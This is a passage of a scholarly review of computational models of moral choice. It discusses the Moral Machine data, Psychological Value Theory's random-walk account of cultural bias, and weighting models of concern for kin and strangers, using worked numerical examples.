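| Group average (m) | Spread in the group (s) | Answers, all sparing the old person (n) | Estimate of w | Predicted chance of sparing the young person next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
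| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.53 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | −1.01 | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.32 | 42% |

A model that left out the group and matched its prediction to the three answers would give a chance of 0 per cent, which is far too confident. The people in the second and last rows gave identical answers but live in different countries. The model predicts that the person in the second row will spare the young person next time and that the one in the last row will spare the old person. These are sensible guesses about typical residents, but they could be wrong about a recent immigrant, and the model would need many more answers to correct them.

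Kim and colleagues estimate all eighteen weights at once, calculating a full distribution for each rather than only the most probable value. They also estimate the correlations between the weights. If the weight on young people had the same spread as the weight on infants and a correlation of 0.8 with it, the drop of 0.47 in the table's second row would lower the estimate for infants by about 0.38, although the visitor has never judged a crash involving an infant.

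Kim and colleagues assume, before seeing any data, that each group's average weights are probably near zero. For the spreads and correlations, they use a standard distribution called LKJ, with a setting that favours weak correlations. LKJ as usually defined covers only correlations, and they give no separate assumption about how much members of a group differ. Anyone rebuilding the model would have to choose one, and the table shows how much that choice matters for a person who gave three answers.

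### What the accuracy test compared

Kim and colleagues drew their test data from 10,000 visitors and compared the model with three simpler ones. The first two gave everybody the same weights, attached to characters in the first and to the abstract features in the second. The third gave each person separate feature weights and learned nothing about one person from another's answers. Each model predicted the last five of a person's thirteen answers, with samples of 4 to 128 people.

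Larger samples improved the accuracy of the full model and the two shared-weight models, but not of the remaining model, which cannot use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the full model's advantage partly to the abstract features, partly to the individual weights and partly to the group.

In this test, though, the group was the whole sample, regardless of country. The result shows that knowing how other visitors answer improves the predictions, but not that knowing how people in the same country answer does. Kim and colleagues include culture in their equations, but they never tested whether it improves the predictions. The only national group they describe in detail is a sample of 99 Danes with 1,287 answers, which they do not compare with any other country.

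Such a test would be easy to run on the public data. A researcher could fit the model once with countries as groups and once with everyone in a single group, then compare how well each version predicts the choices of people who have given only one or two answers, because the group's average matters most for them. The national version uses eighteen national averages, while Psychological Value Theory represents culture with a single number. If the national version did no better than the single-group version, those averages would add complexity without improving predictions.

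### Who answered, and in whose terms

Visitors to the Moral Machine found the site themselves and chose to play, so they were not a random sample. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave demographic information, 27 per cent were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's population on sex, age, income and education, the effects kept the same direction and order, except for the weak preference about pedestrians and passengers. None of the six personal characteristics they examined, including religion and politics, reversed any of the nine preferences.

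These checks make it less likely that the excess of young men explains the main results, but they do not show that the site attracted the same kind of person everywhere. In a country where few people go online or to college, the site's visitors may be much less typical of the population than its visitors in Germany are, and comparing the two countries would then partly mean comparing social classes. Awad and colleagues take some reassurance from the clusters, which broadly match an established map of cultural values.

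The estimates are very precise for the United States and other large countries, but less so for small ones. The smallest country in the analysis had 101 respondents. If each completed one session, they judged about 200 crashes that contrasted young and old, and an age effect of 0.49 would have a standard error of about 0.06. An error of that size could move a small country from one cluster to another. Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model has no layer above the countries. Adding one would reduce this problem by pulling the estimates for poorly measured countries towards the average of all countries.

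Grouping people by country has another drawback, because the model's bell-shaped distribution has only one peak. If half of a country's people always spared the child and half thought that age should not count, the model would describe their views as widely spread around a moderate average that hardly anyone there held.

The model uses the same table of features for everyone. The weight on "old" can be high in one country and low in another, but no country can have a feature that the researchers left out. Visitors for whom religion or caste matters cannot show it, because the characters have neither. The model also cannot represent a culture in which age earns respect only if the person is obeying the law, because it adds up the features separately. Kim and colleagues suggest that a future model could learn the features from data instead of using a fixed table. It could then learn different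 features for different countries, but only from the characters that the website includes.

### The missing option of equal treatment

The Moral Machine's crash scenarios do not offer equal treatment as a choice, although some visitors may think that a car should ignore sex and age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine finds preferences for inequality because it forces people to choose. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time. About half had to pick a side, and 87.7 per cent of them would save women rather than men. The rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally, and 97.9 per cent did so for men and women. Equal treatment was their most common answer on every factor except the number of lives.

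In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third sound nicer. A car that treats children and old people equally could just as well be described as killing them indiscriminately. They also argue that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored age in their own choices. If most people had done that, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

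The wording of the third option explains some of the original result, but not most of it. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version with 843 Americans, which said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. As Awad and colleagues point out, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but it was still 92.6 per cent for sex, 88.8 per cent for fitness and 84.7 per cent for status. Jaywalking was the only question on which a majority, 53.1 per cent, wanted the car to favour one group over the other.

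After a Moral Machine session, visitors could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among 585,531 people who used the sliders, the most common position for sex and fitness was the midpoint. For age, species, number of lives and legal crossing, people mostly set the slider to one side of it. For social status, they mostly wanted equal treatment, even though visitors had favoured high-status characters in the crashes.

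The slider responses support Awad and colleagues on age, but not conclusively. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices they had just made, so visitors who moved it only slightly would have stayed close to that estimate. The result was similar when the researchers counted only visitors who had moved the relevant slider, but those visitors had also started from an estimate based on their choices.

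A choice between two groups may show which features influence people when they have to decide, while a question about rules may show which features they think should count. Kim and colleagues' model predicts choices between groups. It would need different weights for the two tasks to describe someone who leans towards saving an executive but would never approve of a rule that favoured executives. The wish for equal treatment may also vary between cultures, but Bigman and Gray sampled only two Western countries, and the Moral Machine did not offer equal treatment as an option in any country.

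### Strangers in every crash

No character in the Moral Machine is the respondent's child, friend or neighbour. Awad and colleagues write that they did not vary the relationship between respondents and characters, and that their earlier work had found no strong effect of it. In the accepted manuscript of the same paper, they add that the participants in the earlier work were all American. The earlier work therefore gives little reason to expect the same result in other countries.

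The omission cannot be repaired by collecting more answers of the same kind. Suppose that people do favour relatives, and add to the utility of each outcome the term

v × (number of relatives saved)

The number is zero in every outcome of every crash, so the term is zero whether v is 0 or 100. Each answer has the same probability under both values, so even forty million answers can't distinguish between them. If researchers added this feature to Kim and colleagues' model, the estimate of v would be centred on zero because the model's prior is centred there. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that people are impartial.

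Distance might instead reduce how much a person counts overall. Let λ be the weight of a stranger's welfare relative to a close friend's. A feature with weight w among friends then has weight λw among strangers, and we can estimate only the product from the answers. In a country where strangers count for little, λ would be small and choices would be closer to fifty-fifty on every feature of the characters. Choices would look the same in a country where respondents clicked carelessly or did not feel strongly about these features. Some of the national differences in the Moral Machine could therefore reflect how people regard strangers, but we can't check this with the data.

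The closest thing to social distance in these data is respondents' resemblance to the characters. Men and women both preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly. They may have felt closer to the female characters, or they may have had different views about whether sex should count. Even if they did feel closer, the characters were still strangers, so we could infer little from this result about how people treat a sister or a friend.

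The trolley cases have the same limitation, since the visitor must decide what "the man in blue" should do, and nothing indicates that either of them knows the people affected. The limitation remains when language models are given the cases, because the characters are still strangers.

Researchers could get information about v by adding relatives to the crashes, for instance telling visitors that one of the pedestrians is their sister. But visitors would still be judging what a self-driving car should do, and a woman who would swerve to save her sister might not want cars to favour their owners' families. To find out how much closeness counts in people's own decisions, researchers would also need a version in which the visitor is driving.

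## Psychological Value Theory and a single parameter for culture

Kim and colleagues' model uses eighteen average weights to describe a country. In *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023) propose a model that represents culture with a single number. They argue that the value people place on a given kind of person varies little between cultures, so an astronaut's life counts for more than a thief's in both China and the United States. In their model, cultures differ in which mistake people consider worse: killing someone they should have left alone or failing to save someone they should have saved.

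The model comes from Psychological Value Theory, which treats a moral dilemma like any other choice between two things of different value. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu think a general system for judging value is enough to explain why cultures so often agree about right and wrong. Some other theorists attribute this agreement to a separate mental system for moral questions.

### Values measured against a chimpanzee

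Applying the theory requires knowing how much people value someone before they face a dilemma. The psychologist Dale Cohen and three colleagues collected such values from American students for a paper published in 2022. *Psychological Value Theory*, by Cohen, Campbell and Quinlan, describes the procedure. The researchers told participants that a chimpanzee has a "personal value" of 1,000 and asked them to value other items in comparison. Someone who thought a fish was worth a fifth as much would answer 200. Participants could define personal value as they liked and use any number. Each of the 414 participants rated some of a list of 192 items.

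People give different answers, so each item has a distribution of values. The theory assumes that everybody shares this distribution. Under this assumption, a person's sense of what a nun is worth fluctuates from moment to moment, and each answer is a random draw from the shared distribution.

This assumption is bold because it treats a lasting disagreement between two people as a passing fluctuation within one person. It seems workable, at least for American students. Cohen, Campbell and Quinlan used the shared values to predict which of two people each of 83 students would give to. On average, the values accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in how often a student chose the more valued person.

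The researchers then calculate how much two people's distributions overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The overlap between a thief and an astronaut is small, so nearly every value drawn for the astronaut will be higher than one drawn for the thief. When two distributions overlap almost completely, either person's value may be higher.

### An easy pair and a hard pair

In the theory's standard dilemma, one person is about to die, and the decision-maker can save that person only by causing the death of a bystander. The theory models this choice as a random walk. The model repeatedly draws a value for each person and moves one step towards saving whoever has the higher value. The walk ends when it reaches one of two boundaries, "do something" or "do nothing", which determines the choice. The number of steps determines the response time.

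In the simplest version of such a walk, the probability of acting is

P(do something) = (1 − r^z) / (1 − r^N)

where N is the number of steps between the boundaries, z is the number of steps from the starting point to "do nothing", and r is the probability of a step towards "do nothing" divided by the probability of a step towards "do something". The published model also adds noise and gives later evidence slightly more weight.

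Suppose the boundaries are 20 steps apart and the walk starts in the middle. In an easy pair, the astronaut's value is higher than the thief's in 70 per cent of draws. In a hard pair, a police officer's value is higher than a soldier's in only 52 per cent. The table shows the results for these invented numbers, first with no bias and then with the starting point moved six steps towards "do nothing".

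| Pair | Average steps, no bias | More valued person saved, no bias | More valued person saved when condemned, with bias | More valued person saved when the bystander, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut and thief | 25 | over 99.9% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Police officer and soldier | 95 | 69% | 34% | 90% |

The hard pair takes almost four times as long as the easy pair and produces many more errors, defined in the theory as saving the less valued person. Moving the starting point barely affects the easy pair. In the hard pair, it makes the decision-maker much less likely to save the police officer when he is condemned, and more likely to leave him alone when he is the bystander. It also makes "do nothing" answers faster, so response times help to reveal the shift.

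A decision-maker can err by failing to save a condemned person who is worth more (a miss) or by killing a bystander who is worth more (a false alarm). A decision-maker who considers false alarms worse should require more evidence before acting, and a starting point near "do nothing" has that effect. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu model cultural differences as differences in this starting point.

### American values, British and Chinese choices

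Cohen, Quinlan and Liu tested the model by using the American values to predict choices in Britain and China. They used 23 social roles, ranging from a terrorist and a thief to a nun and an astronaut, and gave each participant 120 dilemmas, each with a randomly chosen pair of roles. British participants came from a panel at the University of York, and most were undergraduates. The Chinese participants were students at Beijing Normal University and Tsinghua University.

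The first experiment set one person against another. In the other two, each side could have one person, three to nine people, or 47 to 53 people, so a trial might set 3 nuns against 47 soldiers. In the table, r² is the share of variation the model accounts for, and the bias is how far the starting point moves from the middle towards the "do nothing" boundary.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | r² without a bias | r² with a bias | Estimated bias |
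|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, individuals | 32 of 35 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 10% |
| Britain, groups | 58 of 67 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4% |
| China, groups | 39 of 42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 57% |

In the second British experiment, the bias improved the fit so little that the researchers preferred the model without it. In China, the model failed without a bias. It predicted the same accuracy whether the more valued person was condemned or a bystander, but the students were much more accurate when that person was the bystander.

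These fits are impressive for values collected in another country, but they describe averages. The researchers grouped the dilemmas by overlap and by whether the more valued person was condemned, then fitted the model to the average response times and the percentage of correct choices in each group. A high r² therefore does not mean the model can predict what a particular student will do in a particular dilemma.

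The values used to predict the British or Chinese answers came from Americans, but the researchers estimated four other parameters, or five with the bias, from the answers being predicted. This flexibility does not seem to have inflated the results much. When the researchers fitted the model to part of the data and tested it on the rest, r² was still between 0.82 and 0.89.

The model was also better than one based on the number of lives. The difference in group size accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in how often British participants saved the larger group, and for 31 per cent in China, while a model based on values accounted for 87 per cent in both countries. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu conclude that numbers matter only through their effect on value. That effect seems to be small. In the American ratings, for example, 50 convicts were valued about as much as one.

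That conclusion is hard to reconcile with most people's willingness to pull the lever in the switch dilemma. If five workers were worth hardly more than one, their distributions would overlap almost completely, and the model would predict that about half of people would pull the lever, or fewer if they were biased towards doing nothing. Perhaps people do value five ordinary workers much more than one, or the number of people may matter more when nothing else distinguishes the two groups, which was rarely the case in these experiments.

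### Raising the cost of doing nothing

Cohen, Quinlan and Liu used the starting point to infer how bad their participants thought each kind of error was, but did not measure this directly. In *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, Cohen and Quinlan (2025) tested the idea by changing how bad the errors were in three experiments with students at an American university.

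In the first experiment, the 74 students analysed chose to act in 38 per cent of dilemmas, although acting would have saved the more valued person in about half. In the second, the condemned person would be tortured to death over several days, which should make a miss worse, and the 62 students acted in 44 per cent of dilemmas. The third experiment kept the torture, but in half the dilemmas the bystander would die by humane lethal injection, which should make a false alarm less bad. The 86 students acted in 48 per cent of dilemmas, and their reluctance to act was no longer statistically significant.

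The changes went in the direction that the cost account predicts, but people who simply want to spare others pain would respond in the same way. They would be keener to rescue anyone from torture, whether or not that person was worth more than the bystander. So the bias in this model may include concern for the patients as well as a leaning towards inaction.

The experiments also raised a problem for the starting point, because a different kind of bias fit the results of the first experiment better. This second kind, called an evaluation bias, makes each step of the walk more likely to go towards "do nothing". Cohen and Quinlan compare the dilemma to a race between the condemned person and the bystander, in which the loser dies. Moving the starting point gives every bystander a head start, while an evaluation bias gives every bystander faster shoes. The two biases affect choices in similar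 ways but produce slightly different response times. The best model with only a shifted starting point accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the first experiment, and the best with only an evaluation bias accounted for 89 per cent.

In the model, a bias that favors every bystander equally is equivalent to raising every bystander's value by the same amount. Cohen and Quinlan acknowledge that they can't rule out a change in values, but they consider a bias more likely because, in other research, such biases respond to the consequences of errors while perceptions do not.

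This matters for the claim about culture because the 2023 paper compared only a model without a bias and one with a shifted starting point. If a model in which evidence builds up faster toward one choice also fit the Chinese answers better, those answers would be equally compatible with a difference in values. For example, Chinese students might give more weight to the life of someone who is not in danger. The data are public, so researchers could test whether this third model fits better.

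### How much of the bias is cultural

The Chinese bias is far larger than either British one, but the experiments differed in more than culture. British participants sat in a windowless cubicle at the university and completed practice trials. The Chinese students read a translation on their own computers, at a time of their choosing and without practice.

Careless answering probably does not explain the difference. Students who clicked at random would have chosen the more valued person about half the time, and the researchers found no Chinese participant who scored that low. The wording of the translation is harder to rule out. In the American experiments, adding torture to the story reduced the general bias towards inaction by about 65 per cent among students at one university. A translation that made the killing sound more deliberate, or the rescue less urgent, could also change the bias.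 To test this, researchers could give the Chinese text to bilingual students in Britain, or run the British laboratory procedure in Beijing.

Bias also seems to vary among Western students. The two British experiments gave estimates of 10 and 4 per cent for people from the same panel, but the difference is small and the published tables give no margin of error. The American students in Cohen and Quinlan's first experiment were clearly reluctant to act, choosing to do so in only 39 per cent of the dilemmas in which somebody else would do the killing. Without a bias, the model accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in their answers, compared with 84 and 91 per cent in Britain. These figures are not strictly comparable because the American experiment had more conditions, but they suggest that British results should not be taken to represent the West as a whole.

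The study of trolley cases in 42 countries independently supports a difference in the same direction, since participants in China were among the least willing to sacrifice one person to save others. The direction is therefore better supported than the 57 per cent figure, which comes from 39 students at two universities in Beijing. A modeller should not treat that figure as representative of Chinese people in general.

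The figure also doesn't show how the bias varies between individuals. The same average could come from 39 moderately reluctant students or from a mixture of very reluctant students and others with no bias. The sample probably included few students who refused every sacrifice. Such students would have saved the more valued person in only about half the dilemmas, and the researchers would probably have excluded many of them for performing at chance.

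The label "bias" also covers different motives. A strong rule against killing and a general reluctance to act lead to the same answers, as in the usual trolley cases. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu say that their model does not assume a particular ethical strategy behind the bias. It can therefore measure how reluctant Chinese students are without explaining the reason for their reluctance.

### Whether the values are really the same

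No one in Britain or China rated the roles against a chimpanzee for these experiments. The evidence that values are the same is the good fit obtained with American values, and averages can hide differences about particular roles. In the Chinese experiment, each role appeared in about 9 per cent of the possible pairs. If Chinese students ranked soldiers so far below where Americans did that every easy choice involving a soldier was reversed, accuracy on easy pairs would fall from, say, 95 to about 87 per cent, and the model could account for some of that drop by estimating more noise.

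A more demanding test would compare the roles one at a time. Cohen, Campbell and Quinlan did this for American donors, calculating how often each role won against every other. The same calculation for the Chinese students would show which roles, if any, they valued differently. Asking the students for chimpanzee ratings would be even more direct.

The choice of roles made agreement more likely. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu avoided specific individuals because these do not carry the same information in every culture. For example, they say a cow is probably worth much more to a Hindu than to a Christian, and the reverse is probably true of Jesus. In their view, both belong to the category "deity", whose value could be the same everywhere. But a model that predicts what people will do about a particular cow needs information about who regards it as sacred, which is the kind of knowledge MoralDM stores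 in its lists. The researchers also dropped Members of Parliament from the Chinese experiment because of political sensitivities. The remaining roles include a rapist, a terrorist and a paedophile, whom few people in any culture would value above a nun.

The rule for excluding participants depends on American values too. The researchers removed anyone who chose the more valued person half the time or less, assuming they were not paying attention. Since the American ratings determine who is more valued, the rule would also remove an attentive person with very different values. It excluded one participant from the first British experiment and five from the second. It excluded nobody in China, so it cannot explain the good fit there.

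The Moral Machine results are harder to reconcile with identical values across cultures. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu suspect that decision biases also explain the cultural differences reported in earlier studies, but they say they cannot apply their model to the existing data because other researchers did not measure what it requires. The Moral Machine results still allow a rough check because they average over cases in which the more valued group is condemned and cases in which it is not. In the example with the police officer and the soldier, moving the starting point lowers this average from 69 to 62 per cent. A stronger bias towards doing nothing should therefore weaken every preference at least slightly.

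The Southern cluster of countries does not fit that pattern. Its preference for humans over pets was unusually weak, but its preferences for women and fit people were unusually strong. A single bias towards inaction cannot weaken one preference and strengthen others. Unless these differences come from who visited the website, people in different countries must value at least some of the characters differently.

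Cohen, Quinlan and Liu would not regard this as a refutation. They believe that people evolved to value whatever helped them survive, and they expect small differences between cultures, such as a culture that prefers an elderly man to a girl. To refute the evolutionary claim, they write, researchers would have to find large differences, such as a culture that values rapists over police officers or gang members over Olympians. That may be a reasonable test for a theory of how values evolved, but it is too lenient for a model that is supposed to predict choices like a country's choice between an elderly man and a girl.

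The experiments also cannot distinguish evolved values from learned ones. The researchers point out that nobody evolved to value astronauts. They suggest that people value astronauts for traits such as bravery, skill and rarity, and that shared learning about modern roles may contribute to the agreement. Students in York, Beijing and North Carolina may have learned about astronauts from similar films and news reports. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu note that they tested only students and only 23 roles, and call for tests in other cultures, such as those of South Korea, Brazil and Mali. Cohen and Quinlan added no new countries in their later experiments, and they still cite the 2023 results as evidence that the theory holds across cultures.

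### A relative as an item on the list

None of the 23 roles is the participant's own relative or friend. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu briefly discuss closeness to explain how people can share values even though each parent prefers a different child. One mother values her son above her neighbour's son, and the neighbour does the opposite, but both value "our own children" more than other people's. The theory therefore treats "our own children" as an item with one distribution for everyone. This makes psychological distance part of the patient's description, so the decision-maker needs no parameter for it.

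This lets the theory include favouritism without giving each person a separate set of values. It also suggests a simple way to measure closeness. Researchers could ask people to rate the value of "your sister", "your cousin" and "your neighbour" relative to the chimpanzee, then use the random walk to predict choices and response times when one of them is on the side track.

But the theory does not explain why a sister is worth more than a cousin, or predict how much more. Social discounting has an equation for how value declines with social distance, while this theory treats each relation as a separate item with its own ratings. It also has no rule for combining a relation with a role, as in a cousin who is a thief. Crossing the 23 roles with only six relations would produce 138 items for people to rate.

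An experiment on charitable giving supports modelling closeness as a change in the recipient's value. Cohen, Campbell and Quinlan labelled possible recipients as members of the donor's in-group or out-group, and tested whether the label changed the recipient's value or moved the donor's starting point. A model that ignored the label accounted for 86 per cent of the variation. Letting the label move the starting point raised this to 89 per cent, and letting it change the value raised it to 93 per cent. A group label is a weak proxy for kinship, and the donations were hypothetical. But if the result also holds for relatives in sacrificial dilemmas, the model would represent distance through values and culture through the starting point.

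That division works only if closeness adds the same value in every culture, and research on generosity gives some reason to doubt this. In Liu and colleagues' study, Chinese students were more generous than French students to the closest person but not to the person at position 10. A general leaning towards giving should have made them more generous to both. The Chinese students may instead have valued their families more. To test this, students in Guangzhou and Lyon could rate "your own father" and "your neighbour" on the chimpanzee scale. If the gap between the two ratings were larger in Guangzhou, a single parameter for culture would not be enough.

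## Models that weight or represent people by closeness

Psychological Value Theory needs a separate rating for each relation, whereas two other kinds of model use a general rule. In a weighting model, a person's welfare counts for more the closer she is to the decision-maker. In a representation model, everyone's welfare may count equally, but the decision-maker thinks of close people as individuals and of distant people as a group. Either kind of model could explain why someone treats her brother better than a stranger.

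### Other people's welfare in one's own utility

The most fully worked-out weighting model comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. They start with a selfish decision-maker, whose utility is just her own welfare, and then add other people's utilities to hers:

U_i = (1 − γ_i) R_i + γ_i Σ α_ij R_j

Here R_i is the welfare of the decision-maker, person i, and R_j is the welfare of another person, j. The number γ_i sets how much she cares about others in general, and α_ij sets how much she cares about j in particular, so j's welfare has a weight of γ_i times α_ij. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call such utilities recursive because the same step can be repeated, so that she also cares about the people who matter to those she cares about.

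Nobody could learn a separate α for every person on earth, so the model builds each α from a few principles:

α_ij = φ_ij + Σ w_p f_p(i, j)

Each f_p is 1 if the two people have a certain relationship and 0 otherwise, and w_p is the weight the decision-maker gives that relationship. The six principles cover kin, members of her own group, all people, people with whom she exchanges favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and the self. The weight on the self is 1 − γ, and the six weights add up to 1. The term φ_ij stands for any personal feeling that the principles do not explain, such as love for a particular cousin.

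Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.15 to her group and 0.05 to all people. Her brother falls under the last three principles, so his α is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5. A stranger from her own group has an α of 0.2, and a stranger from another group has 0.05. Ruth also gives herself 0.5 and her group 0.15, but she gives only 0.1 to kin and 0.25 to all people. Her brother would have an α of 0.5, a stranger from her own group 0.4, and a stranger from another group 0.25.

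The table shows how likely each woman is to pull the lever in the switch dilemma. The probabilities come from the same S-shaped choice equation as before, with each life worth 10 units of welfare.

| Person on the side track | Five people on the main track | Ana pulls the lever | Ruth pulls the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger from her own group | Strangers from her own group | 98% | over 99% |
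| Her brother | Strangers from her own group | 92% | over 99% |
| Her brother | Strangers from another group | 22% | 98% |

Ana and Ruth value their brothers equally. The weights add up to 1, and a brother usually belongs to all three categories (kin, group and all people), so a larger weight on kin mostly reduces the value placed on strangers. In this model, someone who strongly favours her family therefore places little value on strangers.

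The model also predicts that enough strangers will always outweigh a brother. For Ana, it takes more than ten strangers from another group. Modeling someone who would never sacrifice her brother, however many strangers were at stake, requires a different equation.

The model is also limited because it treats each relationship as either present or absent, so a second cousin counts as much as a sister if both are kin. It would need several grades of kinship, each with its own weight, to reproduce the gradual decline found in research on social discounting. The weights also stay the same in every situation, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a parent who may normally favour her own child must treat all the children equally when she chaperones a school trip.

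### Learning the weights from other people's choices

Children rarely hear anyone state these weights, but they can infer them from the choices adults make. Suppose a child sees Ana give her brother 10 units of welfare instead of giving 30 to a stranger from another group. Someone with Ana's family-centred weights would make this choice 85 per cent of the time, and someone with Ruth's weights 22 per cent. If the child first thought both sets of weights equally likely, she should now be 79 per cent confident that Ana has the family-centred set, and 94 per cent confident after a second choice of the same kind. She can then predict how Ana will treat a future niece.

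The model's learner does this for all the weights at once. It uses the hierarchical structure that Kim and colleagues later used for the Moral Machine, so what it learns about one member of a group helps it estimate another member's weights.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the learner only in simulations of a society of 20 agents, divided into two groups, in which each agent had one relative. The agents either gave up some of their own welfare to help someone else or chose which of two others to help. The learner mostly observed its own relative and group. Its estimates of their weights quickly became accurate, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. The published results are for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observed choices, an average of 25 to 100 per agent. That is more than "a few", although the learner had useful estimates early on.

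The researchers did not fit the model to human judgements. The agents also made their choices by the equation the learner assumed, an advantage no psychologist has. The learner's success shows that the weights can be recovered if people decide in this way, but not that they do. Kim and colleagues fitted a version of the model to people's answers, but it has no weight for kinship, so the version with kinship still needs to be fitted to human data.

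There is some evidence that people learn about each other in roughly this way. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, participants predicted the choices of two agents who could earn money by giving a stranger electric shocks. One agent demanded more than five times as much money per shock as the other. A model in which participants steadily revised their estimate of each agent's aversion to harm accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in predictions in the laboratory and 76 per cent online. Participants more readily revised their opinion of the agent who demanded less money. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not build this difference into their learner. However, Yu and colleagues' participants had to estimate only one number for each agent, and the victim was always a stranger.

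Besides learning other people's weights, learners in the simulations set their own in two ways. They moved their weights towards those of people they cared about, such as a parent, and they adjusted their principles to fit their attachments. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a father who regards gay people as outsiders and then learns that his child is gay. He can resolve the conflict by giving less weight to his own group and more to people in general.

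In simulations, attachments to individuals can change a whole society's values. In one set, the agents began with a strong preference for kin and their own group, and some agents in each generation became attached to a randomly chosen agent. When 5 per cent did so, the society's values hardly changed. When 25 per cent did, impartial principles were dominant after three generations. The change took about ten generations if agents mostly became attached to those they already met often, and values hardly changed if agents did not adjust their principles to fit their attachments. The result therefore depends on the assumption that people resolve such conflicts by changing their principles. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that a father, for example, might instead make an exception for his child or live with the contradiction.

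*A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes instead that people give more weight to someone's welfare if taking it into account has led to better results than they expected, and less if the results were worse. Its simulations compare market environments, which reward cooperation with strangers, with non-market ones. Two societies could then differ in their concern for strangers because cooperating with strangers had been more rewarding in one of them, even if nobody copied their parents' principles.

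### Paying more to spare a stranger

Weighting models usually give the decision-maker's own welfare a large weight and a stranger's a small one. Yu and colleagues describe results from choices between money and electric shocks, which suggest that this weighting is wrong in at least one kind of case.

The value of the more harmful option is

V(harm) = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where κ is aversion to harm, Δm is the extra money for the participant and Δs is the extra shocks, which go either to the participant or to an anonymous stranger. The usual choice equation turns V into a probability, with an added parameter for how consistently the person chooses. Someone is indifferent when V is 0, which happens when the money offered per shock is

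Δm / Δs = κ / (1 − κ)

If money is in pounds, a κ of one third means the participant wants 50p for each extra shock, and a κ of one half means they want £1. The higher average κ for strangers, which Yu and colleagues call hyperaltruism, appeared in several studies. Another research group found the same pattern with a different task.

The effect also appears in an online version with imaginary shocks and money. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that participants chose the less harmful option in 46 per cent of trials when the shocks were for someone else and 37 per cent when they were for themselves. They were more reluctant to hurt a stranger than themselves, but they still took the extra money more often than not in both conditions.

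One possible explanation is that participants wanted to look good in front of the experimenter. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* used the same task with real shocks and, to guard against this, assured participants that their decisions were anonymous and confidential, but such assurances cannot remove people's wish to think well of themselves.

These results are a problem for any curve in which concern is highest for the self and falls with distance. Suppose Ana wants 50p to accept a shock. By her weights, she should want only 10p to shock a stranger from her own group and 2.5p to shock one from another group. The participants' prices went in the opposite direction.

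Giving strangers a larger welfare weight would explain how much people charge to hurt them, but it would also predict too much generosity. If a stranger's welfare mattered more to Ana than her own, she should also give her money to any stranger who would enjoy it as much as she would. People generally don't do this, and Yu and colleagues cite evidence that people value others' profits far less than their own. A single welfare weight therefore can't describe both how people share money and how much they charge to hurt someone.

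One solution is to lower the value of money earned by hurting a stranger. If that money were worth half as much to Ana, her price would double from 50p to £1, even if the stranger's pain counted no more than her own. In the brain-scanning study that Yu and colleagues describe, people who were more hyperaltruistic showed a weaker response to such money in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards. No region showed a matching difference in its response to the stranger's pain.

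The same study links this loss of value to blame. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex was strongest for the choices that a separate group judged most blameworthy, such as causing a lot of pain for very little money. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral norms make the money less tempting in the first place. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the extra reluctance comes from being the one who does the harm, and only partly, if at all, from concern for the victim.

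Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe, but did not simulate, an extension to their model that could accommodate this. In it, the decision-maker loses some utility whenever she breaks a rule. If Ana lost utility worth more than 40p for each shock she gave somebody else, she would charge more to shock a stranger from her own group than to be shocked herself. Her welfare weights could stay the same, so she would still share little money with strangers.

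People's concern for others seems to fall with distance. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* cites earlier findings that people value a stranger's life less than a relative's, and that Spanish participants approved more of sacrificing oneself to save Spaniards than to save Americans. According to *Influence of Self-Relevance and Reputational Concerns on Altruistic Moral Decision Making*, people are also more willing to give up their own interests for family and friends. A modeller can keep this decline as long as they don't treat the self as the closest person.

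Adding a friend as a third possible recipient in the shock task could test this directly. If concern declines with distance among other people, participants should charge more to shock a friend than a stranger, and more to shock either one than to shock themselves.

### Distance in a model of mind reading

In *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, Bello and Bringsjord (2013) use distance to organise what a person knows rather than to set how much others count. They write for researchers who want to build machines that make moral judgements. Philosophers disagree about free will, what a person is and who can be held responsible, so Bello and Bringsjord suggest studying the everyday concepts people use to judge such matters. They prefer models of how the human mind works to models of an ideally rational agent.

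Their case study concerns people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They hypothesise that much of the variation in these intuitions comes from mind reading (the ability to work out what others think and want) working together with the way people organise their concepts. To explore this, they added constraints based on Trope and Liberman's work on psychological distance to a 2007 computer model of mind reading. They describe their results as initial.

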